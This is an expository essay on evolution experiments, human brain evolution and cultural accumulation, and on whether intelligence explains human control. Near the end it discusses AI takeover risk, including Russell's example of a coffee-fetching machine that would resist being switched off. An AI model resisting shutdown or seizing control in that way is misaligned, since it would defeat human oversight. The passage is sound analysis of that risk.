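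The ancestor was genetically close to the trait. One mutation accidentally copied a stretch of DNA, placing the citrate gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. A second let cells recover succinate, a useful substance they lose when they take in citrate. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, these two changes are enough for full citrate use, but evolution apparently couldn't reach it without earlier mutations.

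Later work suggests why. Early in the population's history, some cells had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of others. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, this seems to have changed their metabolism so that a little citrate became slightly helpful instead of harmful. Timing also mattered, because early on, cells with some other large improvement would have outcompeted a weak citrate user. By generation 31,000, large improvements had become rare, and a weak citrate user could survive long enough to get better. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes the innovation as contingent on a lineage keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided.

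Early steps toward intelligence may also have given only a small advantage that competitors would normally wipe out. The wait for those steps would then depend on what else was evolving at the time, which Carter's model leaves out.

### Getting the same trait in weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long delay was an artifact of Lenski's method. They gave bacteria citrate with little or no other food and starved them for a week or more at a time, so that any cell able to use citrate had a large advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the first after 12 generations. The four whose genomes they sequenced had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's citrate-using bacteria.

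In one set of experiments, they used the same low citrate level as Lenski but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily. Within nine weeks, citrate users appeared in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, in 4 of 12 flasks of strain B, and in 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain, which descends from B. They argued that daily transfers had favored fast growth on glucose and diluted away the early mutants. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, agreed that "historical contingency" might need reinterpreting. They think the first step is an extra copy of the whole citrate region. Such copies are unstable, so they help only if selection continues for a long time, and Lenski's bacteria were under that selection only briefly each day.

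Blount and Lenski replied that they had never claimed the trait was hard to evolve under all conditions. They also objected to the count of 12 generations because it leaves out cells that divide while others die during the weeks of starvation. The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* presents the dispute as more about semantics than science.

The critics showed that citrate use isn't intrinsically rare. But they didn't rerun Lenski's conditions from early and late cells, so their results can't explain why late cells did better there. They calculated that the two key mutations should occur together in about one cell in 100 trillion, and Lenski's experiment had close to 100 trillion cells. If citrate use depended only on that coincidence, early cells would have had the same chance as late ones. The mutations also didn't have to coincide, because weak citrate users had been in the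 population for more than a thousand generations before strong ones took over.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues' own counts also show an effect of history. K-12 succeeded in 94 percent of its flasks, compared with 42 percent for the two B strains together. They explain that Lenski's strain had long ago lost five letters of DNA from a gene that helps switch on succinate recovery, and that this accident, though unrelated to citrate, kept its citrate users weak.

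In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) say that a remark in the 2016 paper, that the long-term experiment negates Gould's theory, referred to Lenski's own early interpretation, before the citrate-using bacteria appeared.

The experiment and its critics together suggest that a trait can be highly contingent in one environment and almost certain in another. The hard-steps model gives each transition a single expected waiting time, but in these experiments the wait fell from 15 years to a few weeks when the selection changed. If something similar is true of intelligence, it may have been absent from land for 400 million years more because those environments didn't favor it than because it was difficult to evolve.

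### Rewarding the steps in between

In 2003, Lenski and colleagues reran evolution in software using Avida, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for computing time. According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, these conditions are enough for the code to evolve. Code that performed certain logical operations received extra computing time and so copied itself faster. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two binary numbers and marks every position where they match.

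EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the environment also rewarded eight simpler operations, but in none of 50 when it rewarded only EQU. The simpler operations were useful long before EQU existed, and they provided parts that later mutations could combine. No single simpler operation was essential, and different populations reached EQU by different routes. In the population the researchers examined most closely, the mutation just before the one that completed EQU sharply reduced fitness, but EQU didn't work without it.

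This demonstrates the answer to Wallace's puzzle about abstract thought, which is that selection can build a complex ability if its parts are useful for other reasons. The result also depends heavily on which parts the environment rewards. The researchers chose those rewards, so 23 out of 50 doesn't give the odds of any natural trait evolving. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* found that complex operations evolved more readily in Avida when the digital organisms evolved alongside parasites.

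### Yeast that stopped living alone

The evolution of multicellular animals is usually listed as a candidate hard step, but yeast experiments suggest that the first stage of becoming multicellular can be easy. William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) let tubes of single-celled brewer's yeast stand briefly each day, then moved only what had sunk to the bottom into fresh liquid. This favored clusters, which sink faster than single cells, and all ten populations evolved them within 60 days. Losing one gene can produce these clusters, called snowflake yeast, by leaving daughter cells attached to their mothers (*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*).

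*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the procedure with a dairy yeast whose lineage separated from brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. All ten populations formed multicellular clusters within about 70 generations. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* put six populations of each species under selection. Clusters appeared in every dairy yeast population after 7 days, but none appeared in brewer's yeast until day 19.

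How cells first join together can also affect how they evolve later. Snowflake yeast cells stay attached after dividing, while floc yeast forms clumps when free cells stick together. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* followed 40 populations for 24 weeks. Floc came to sink 12 times as fast as at the start, and snowflake yeast only 1.3 times as fast. But each new snowflake cluster starts from a single cell, so its cells are almost always genetically identical and selection rarely favors competition between them. Floc clumps can mix different lineages, which makes it easier for cells that exploit the group to spread. In a much longer experiment, some snowflake populations evolved clusters up to 20,000 times their original size over 600 rounds of selection.

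One objection is that yeasts descend from multicellular fungi and may have kept some genes useful for multicellularity. Matthew Herron and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using a single-celled green alga whose ancestors were probably never multicellular. They added a predator that eats single cells, and two of five populations evolved multicellular forms within about 750 generations. Multicellularity evolved less reliably than in the yeast experiments, but still quickly by evolutionary standards.

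None of these clusters has nerves, muscles or anything resembling an animal's development. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selecting for fast sinking isn't meant to imitate any particular pressure in nature. The experiments make it unlikely that getting cells to stay together was the hard part of evolving animals, but they can't rule out a hard step between a cluster and a worm.

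### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Replays with animals are much slower, but a few generations are enough to measure the drawbacks of a larger brain. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size relative to body length. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Because they could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, they let each pair breed first and then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains. This gave them three large-brained and three small-brained lines.

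The lines differed in relative brain size by about 9 percent after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 percent after four generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4 percent after five, and an 11.9 percent difference in the number of neurons. If both sets of lines moved equally far from their starting point, the large-brained fish gained about 1.5 to 2 percent in relative brain size per generation.

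At 1.5 percent per generation, a brain would triple in size in about 73 generations. For humans, that would take less than 2,000 years, whereas the actual tripling took three million. No population could keep up that pace for long, because it would run out of suitable genetic variation and the drawbacks of further growth would increase. Still, a shortage of heritable variation probably isn't why hominin brains grew so slowly.

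The drawbacks of larger brains appeared almost at once. Large-brained males had guts about 20 percent smaller than those of males from the small-brained lines, and for females the difference was about 8 percent. Large-brained pairs also had 19 percent fewer offspring in their first brood than small-brained pairs. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* tested whether the large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more eagerly or digesting food better. They did neither, and large-brained females grew more slowly when young. These fish were fed regularly in tanks, so the drawbacks might well be greater in the wild.

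The benefits are less clear. In the original study, large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols led to food, but males showed no advantage. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) then found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size made no difference to the strategies females used when the researchers repeatedly switched which choice earned food. Brain size also affected survival among predators, but only in females (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*).

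A larger brain therefore seems to help with some tasks, in one sex or the other, while its costs are more consistent. This fits the fossil record, in which brains grew in bursts in a few groups and stayed small in most. The guppies also show how brains might grow without selection for intelligence. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that large-brained males also had more developed sexual traits, so females that chose showy mates could have been selecting for larger brains by accident.

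### Human DNA in other brains

Geneticists can test individual changes from human evolution by putting them into animals or organoids, small balls of tissue grown from stem cells that imitate part of a developing organ. Most of this work concerns progenitors, the dividing cells in an embryo's brain that produce neurons. If progenitors divide for longer before turning into neurons, the cortex ends up with more neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes basal progenitors, a group that multiplies greatly in primates and supplies most of the neurons in the upper layers of the cortex.

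The human gene *ARHGAP11B* affects these cells. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and other living apes don't have it. In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues made mouse embryos express it. The embryos developed more basal progenitors, and in about half the cases their normally smooth cortex began to fold. A year later, the same group showed that this effect depends on a single-letter change in the gene's DNA that occurred some time after the copying. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmoset fetuses, whose cortex grew larger, with more upper-layer neurons and some folds. In 2022, Jan Fischer and colleagues added it to chimpanzee organoids, where it doubled the number of dividing basal progenitors. Blocking it in human organoids reduced the number of these cells to about the chimpanzee level.

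The *NOTCH2NL* genes also come from partial copying. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions, and the human version seems to have been repaired three to four million years ago, shortly before hominin brains began to expand rapidly. Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) deleted these genes from human organoids, and the progenitors turned into neurons too early. Adding one of the genes to mouse organoids delayed this change. People missing the chromosome region that contains these genes often have small heads, and people with extra copies of it often have large ones, although the region also contains other genes.

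Other changes affect when and how strongly a gene is active. Geneticists have identified about 3,000 human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. One of them, the enhancer HARE5, controls a gene that helps progenitors multiply. According to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes*, HARE5 has changed by ten letters in humans and six in chimpanzees since the two lineages split. In 2015, Lomax Boyd and colleagues gave mice an extra copy of the gene, controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. Progenitors divided faster with the human version, and the cortex was about 12 percent larger. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that the experiment didn't control for where the new DNA landed in the mouse genome, which can affect how strongly a gene is active.

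Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues dealt with that problem in 2025 by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version in its normal position. The mice had a cortex about 6.5 percent larger, so the effect still appeared in this stricter test, though it was about half the size that the first experiment had suggested. They also had more excitatory neurons, and activity in different regions of the cortex was more independent. In human and chimpanzee cells, four human-specific DNA letters accounted for the enhancer's greater activity.

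Other enhancers may affect how neurons work together. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* links one of them to cognitive flexibility and the growth of neural cells. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes a change near the gene *CBLN2*. When researchers put the human sequence into mice, the mice had denser connections in the front of the cortex. Chimpanzees and bonobos share this change, so it happened before their lineage split from ours.

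The organoid experiments show that human brain development now depends on some of these changes, but they don't show that a large brain couldn't have evolved without them. Several other large-brained mammals also have greatly expanded basal progenitors, without *ARHGAP11B*. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* identifies several hundred regions of DNA that may regulate these cells differently in different species, many of them probably with small effects. If many different mutations can make a cortex larger, no particular one was necessary. Making more neurons may also be the easy part, since a mouse with human HARE5 still has a mouse's cortex, and no experiment has yet identified a change that produces language or abstract reasoning.

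### What laboratories can't rerun

These experiments show that history can affect which traits evolve and that larger brains have costs, but none of them reruns the evolution of human-level intelligence. The seven million years since our split from chimpanzees span about 280,000 human generations. Guppies with two generations a year would need about 140,000 years to go through as many, and that would cover only the last part of the history that led to human intelligence.

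Time is one obstacle, and another is that the researchers do the selecting. The guppy breeders chose the parents with the largest brains, and the yeast researchers kept the cells that sank fastest. Both experiments measure how a population responds to strong selection for a trait. They can't show how often nature selects for intelligence, which is what Mayr and Sagan disagreed about.

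## Whether intelligence is what gave humans control of their environment

The second step in the argument from human origins to greater minds is that intelligence is the main source of human control over the environment. Control here means changing the environment to suit one's own ends. Organisms can be abundant or have large effects on their environment without controlling it in this sense. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that bacteria contain more than a thousand times as much carbon as people do, and ants outnumber people by more than a million to one. Photosynthetic bacteria changed the air far more than industry has, but they did so by releasing oxygen as a waste product, not to suit their own ends.

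Many animals change their surroundings to suit themselves. Beavers dam streams, and termites build ventilated mounds. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich say in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artifacts weren't obviously more complex than those of species with limited minds and no cultural learning. Humans are unusual in how many kinds of changes they can make, and in how many kinds of places. A beaver builds much the same dam wherever it lives, while people have invented new ways of living in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic without waiting for their genes to change. The dates don't fit very well with the obvious explanation for this range, which is intelligence.

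### Large brains long before large-scale control

*Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 75 percent of the modern size, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013). Its handaxe then remained almost the only kind of tool in the archaeological record for over a million years, and the design hardly changed. *Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as ours 300,000 years ago, but stayed mostly in Africa for the next 240,000 years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, date the main expansion out of Africa to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, the arrival in Australia to 45,000 and the arrival at the Arctic Ocean to 30,000. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. Steam engines have existed for about 0.1 percent of our species' history.

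If a large brain were enough for control, control should have followed much sooner. Brains may have kept changing internally after they stopped growing. That might explain the delay before people left Africa, but it can't easily explain the delay before farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico began farming independently, within several thousand years of one another, after their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. No new gene could have spread among them in time, so any inborn abilities that farming required were probably present in their common ancestors, who lived at least 45,000 years ago.

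Climate explains part of the remaining delay. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was too dry and changeable and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. But chimpanzees lived through the same warming and didn't start farming. By then people, unlike chimpanzees, had some combination of better minds and a large stock of inherited knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

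### Reasoning faster than prey can evolve

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) develops an idea of John Tooby and Irven DeVore to argue that reasoning was the main source of human control over the environment. Nearly every food except fruit is part of some other organism, which has evolved speed, armor or poison to avoid being eaten. Predators normally overcome these defenses by evolving too, which takes many generations. People can work out how to build a trap or remove a poison within a lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. Humans therefore have a large advantage wherever they can work out cause and effect.

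Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognize an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fan smoke into it, and seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. On one hunt the men dug several holes and missed. One of them then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo at once.

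Pinker thinks that reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation among unrelated people, since each makes the others more useful. Knowledge is unusually good to trade because the giver keeps it. Language makes knowledge easy to share and is flexible enough to cover almost any subject. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word, a 20-word sentence can take about 10²⁰ forms. Pinker also proposes an answer to Wallace's puzzle about abstract thought, that people reuse concepts that evolved for dealing with objects. For example, we say that an inheritance "went to" someone, as if it had moved through space, and we can reason about who owns it now much as we would about where a stone has landed.

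Pinker's theory predicts that genes involved in intelligence, language and social life will show signs of natural selection. His main example was *FOXP2*, a gene that impairs speech when damaged. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse set of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on it, so that example is weaker than it looked. Confirming the prediction also wouldn't favor Pinker's theory over its main rival, which likewise predicts that natural selection improved the brain.

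He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, "other than what we call 'history'". His account therefore relies on history to explain why many clever people had little control of their environment for so long.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Boyd and his colleagues explain human success by cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. They agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain human success.

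Boyd and colleagues' main example is the Central Inuit, who lived on and around King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35°C. Their snow houses, lined with skins and entered through a long low tunnel, stayed at 10 to 20°C. They burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. For bows they had only driftwood, horn and antler, which are weak under tension, so they lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches. Boyd and colleagues think a reader left alone on the beach in November could not work all this out.

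Something close to this experiment happened to the British explorer Sir John Franklin, whose ships became trapped in the ice off the island in 1846. All 129 of his crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the local Netsilik people how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived.

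The comparison between the Inuit and Franklin's crew is imperfect. The Inuit lived in small groups, and 129 men in one place might have starved even with good harpoons. Lead poisoning from tinned food may also have weakened the crew.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years they had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although their streams were full of fish. They remembered that these things had existed but couldn't make them. When migrants from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, they took up all three immediately, and their population began to grow. They were as intelligent as other humans and had good reason to reinvent the kayak, but they hadn't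 managed it by the time the migrants came.

### Why copying alone doesn't help

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that being able to copy techniques need not make a species better off, even though copying takes less effort than inventing. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 units of food, that working it out uses up 2, and that the environment changes in one generation out of ten, which makes old techniques useless. People who work it out for themselves end up with 8 units. The first few imitators avoid that loss and are right nine times out of ten, so they average 9, and imitation spreads. But imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose technique may be out of date. Once about 56 percent of people imitate, imitators are right only eight times out of ten and average 8 units, the same as everyone would have had if nobody had copied.

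Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying helps a population only if it also makes the population better at producing useful knowledge. People might copy when a problem is hard and think for themselves when it is easy. They might start from an inherited design and improve it slightly, since small changes to a good bow are much more likely to help than a new bow designed from scratch. Or they might copy whoever is most successful, without knowing which of that person's habits matter.

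The history of a small keel on Greenland kayaks combines reasoning, copying and accident. Hunters there couldn't shoot from a kayak because it veered off course when they put down the paddle. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders, which worked badly. Younger men copied him but were embarrassed by their crude versions, so they hid them under the waterline. The plates kept the kayak straight in that position, and hunters improved the design over the next 50 years. Boyd and colleagues tell the story to show how much accident and copying contribute. But Reimer also understood the problem and tested solutions to it, as Pinker would expect.

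In other cases, people benefit from a practice without understanding it. Pregnant women in parts of Fiji avoid certain fish that can contain toxins. They all know the taboo but give quite different reasons for it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes another case, the processing of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Small amounts of cyanide can't be tasted but do serious harm over many years. Someone who trusted her own judgment would reasonably skip the last stages of soaking and toasting, and would slowly poison her family.

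### Whether isolation cost Tasmania its tools

If control depends on shared knowledge, a population that becomes too small might lose that control. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with about two dozen kinds of tool, one of the simplest tool kits ever recorded. They had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets or fitted clothing.

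In Henrich's model, each of *N* learners copies the most skilled person in the population. A typical copy falls short of the original by α. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the original by luck or insight. The average skill changes each generation by −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577). A larger population has more such learners, so skill increases if *N* is above a threshold and decreases if it is below. The threshold rises steeply as techniques get harder to copy. If α is eight times β, about 1,700 people are enough to maintain the technique, but if α is nine times β, it takes about 4,500, which is more than lived in Tasmania. The model predicts that a shrinking population will keep its simple tools and lose its complicated ones.

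Critics have disputed both the model and the history. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on how harsh and risky their environment is, not on the size of their population, so Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that foragers learn mostly from parents and other people close to them, not from the best craftsman on the island. The evidence for loss is also weak. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record around 3,500 years ago, and fish bones at about the same time. But Tasmanians may never have used boomerangs, for example, in which case they didn't forget how to make them. Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians stopped fishing because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time.

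Evidence from elsewhere gives Henrich some support. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies in the Pacific and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula had 13 kinds for about 1,100 people, and Hawaii had 71 for about 275,000. Ten islands is a small sample, and Hawaii differs from Malekula in much more than population. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* also reviews laboratory studies which found that designs are more likely to improve in larger or partly connected groups. A small population can lose valuable technology, as the Polar Inuit did, but it isn't clear that the Tasmanians did.

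### Comparing toddlers with apes

Giving people and apes the same tests is a direct way to find out what is special about human minds. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger amount of food, or using a stick to reach something. Six were about other minds, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

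On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right, while the apes got 33 to 36 percent. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and orangutans about 59 percent. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that appear early in life and let children learn everything else from the people around them. Wobber (2014) later compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos and found that the children were already ahead on social tasks at two and further ahead at four.

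This is good evidence that social skills develop early in humans, but it doesn't show that better individual reasoning gives human adults little advantage. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with animals whose brains had nearly finished developing. Children who match a ten-year-old chimpanzee at two and a half may later surpass it partly through ordinary brain growth. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect.

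The social tests were also harder for the apes because they had to read a human's gaze and gestures rather than another ape's. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. Perhaps apes are hardly cleverer than monkeys, despite their larger brains, but Schmitt and colleagues warn that researchers designed the tasks around human skills and may therefore miss much of what other primates can do and how they differ.

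### Puzzle boxes

Other experiments test for cumulative learning directly. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage depended on completing the one before it and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin had reached it after 53 hours. Within two and a half hours, at least two children had reached it in five of the eight groups of children. The children also taught one another, copied one another and shared the stickers they won, and those who received the most help got furthest. The chimpanzees and capuchins did hardly any of this.

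Children copy even when it makes them less efficient. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Chimpanzees mostly leave those steps out, while children repeat them all. Copying every step is the right habit for anyone learning to prepare manioc, because skipping a step that seems unnecessary can leave cyanide in the food.

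In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing case of animals building up, through social learning, a complex skill that none could have learned alone. Two studies published in 2024 weakened part of that claim. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened only if they pushed one tab and then another. No bee solved it alone in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first step, and 5 of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence by watching them. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a similar problem with 66 chimpanzees for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained two, 14 others learned it.

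Bees and chimpanzees can therefore learn from others what they apparently can't discover for themselves. But in both studies, people had to supply the innovation, and nobody has shown that the animals would improve it.

### Accumulation that doesn't stop

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that other species also build up changes over generations and pass them on accurately, so neither ability can explain why humans became so dominant. Morgan gives two examples in an Arizona State University article about the paper, *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives.

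They find that the process can continue indefinitely only in humans. Morgan suggests that other animals can't easily imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. Making porridge, for example, means collecting the equipment, combining the ingredients, cooking and serving, and each of these has its own steps that have to come in the right order. People can keep adding layers to such a plan, so there is no obvious limit to what they can learn to make.

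The ants are a poor example of culture, since the fungus did most of the evolving. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that the proposed animal cases typically lack the sustained increase in complexity seen in humans, and that they remain controversial. But this disagreement is partly about the word "cumulative", which researchers have never defined consistently. Both sides agree that animal traditions stop developing and that human ones so far haven't.

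Open-endedness might also help explain why large brains came so long before large-scale control. A million years of nearly identical handaxes looks more like an animal tradition than like modern technology. If early humans could pass on a skill but couldn't extend it indefinitely, a brain three-quarters the size of ours wouldn't have given them much power. The capacity for open-ended culture would then have appeared sometime between the early handaxe makers and the common ancestors of living people, though archaeologists can't yet say when. It's also possible that handaxes changed so little because they were good enough.

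### Whether the two accounts conflict

Pinker and Boyd disagree less than they seem to. Neither thinks that a person alone in the Arctic could invent everything needed to live there, or that a chimpanzee could learn it all from the Inuit. The Polar Inuit show that people need inherited knowledge as well as human brains. Chimpanzees raised in human homes didn't grow up to be anything like humans, which shows that inherited knowledge isn't enough without something like a human brain.

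Researchers disagree about whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. The wheels got faster over chains of five people, but the participants' understanding of why didn't improve. This supports Boyd's view, at least for a device with only four weights to adjust. It would be much harder to improve a vaccine this way, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the importance of causal reasoning as an open question.

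They also disagree about what came first. A brain that can use culture is of little benefit where there is no culture, which may be why such brains evolved so rarely. Boyd and colleagues suggest that as useful knowledge accumulated, it favored brains that could store more of it, and that this may explain the rapid growth of human brains over the past 500,000 years. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that the way of life came first. Hunter-gatherers live in small camps, cooperate with people they aren't related to and often move between camps, so they have many people to learn from. On this view, teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this way of life. If so, another species would need the right social life as well as a good brain, and octopuses, which mostly live alone, would be unlikely to develop technology however clever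 they became.

Intelligence is the main source of human control over the environment only if it includes the ability to learn from and communicate with others. Individual problem-solving is also necessary, but people were good at it for a very long time before they controlled much of their environment.

### From gorillas to machines

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses humans' power over gorillas to warn about artificial intelligence. Humans and gorillas share an ancestor that lived perhaps ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only if people let them. There are only about a thousand mountain gorillas, and they would probably be extinct if people hadn't protected them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep control of their future after building machines much more intelligent than themselves.

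The history of humans and gorillas is not a simple precedent. For most of the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has shared Africa with gorillas, it probably had little effect on their numbers, despite having a brain about three times as large. Humans gained control over gorillas' fate when they had farms, guns and a population of billions. Greater intelligence was necessary for that, but it wasn't sufficient, and it took a very long time to have this effect.

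In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself more intelligent. He argued that most of what we call human intelligence is in our civilization, not our brains. A very clever person raised without language or tools would achieve almost nothing, and a single clever machine might not achieve much either. If power comes from millions of people building on one another's work, machines should gain it slowly enough for people to respond.

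But the same facts can make machines look more dangerous. Steel, horses, local allies and smallpox helped the Spanish under Cortés conquer the Aztecs, though the Spanish had no advantage in inborn intelligence. So a group with better technology and enough help can take control from another even if its members are no more intelligent. Machines might do the same if they could accumulate knowledge faster than people do.

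Unlike early humans, AI systems wouldn't have to start from nothing. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of what people took thousands of years to discover. They can also share what they learn more easily than people can. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, pointed out that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then combine the results, as if thousands of people could each take a different course and all learn what every course taught.

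Humans learn much more slowly than a machine can copy a trained network. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* argues that as knowledge becomes more complex, each generation has to spend more effort learning it before adding anything new, and that this limits how much a culture can accumulate. Copying a trained network avoids most of that effort. In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α, the skill lost in copying, to zero, and then even a population of one can keep a skill forever.

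This reply answers the claim that machines must build up their knowledge as slowly as humanity did, but it doesn't show that they would quickly surpass us. The Polar Inuit could describe a kayak but not build one, and written records similarly leave out much practical knowledge. Copying also spreads discoveries without producing new ones, and a machine would have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether a drug works or a crop survives a drought. Meanwhile, people would keep what they already know and could use machines to add to it. Gorillas had no comparable advantage, and they couldn't influence how humans developed.

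Pinker himself, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), rejects the comparison for another reason. He argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine what the goals are. Humans want power because they evolved by competing with one another, and a machine that engineers design needn't want it. Russell replies that a machine doesn't have to want power for its own sake. A machine told to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. But whether it could stop them would depend on the tools, knowledge and helpers it had.

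## Which limits on human thinking come from biology

A mind built another way could exceed the limits on human thinking if only evolved brains have them, but if they apply to anything that thinks, even the best machine might not think much better than a person. People look highly intelligent next to other animals, but *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests also judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to the most that is physically possible.

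Some limits on human thinking come from inherited design. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so every animal brain still uses the same basic kind of cell as the earliest nervous systems. Other limits are trade-offs that suited ancestral conditions, such as keeping the brain small enough to feed in a bad year. Physical limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. For example, no signal travels faster than light, and erasing information always gives off some heat. Only physical limits count against the view that human limits could have been different if evolution had gone differently, and most of the constraints that biologists have measured mix these three kinds.

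### Feeding and growing a large brain

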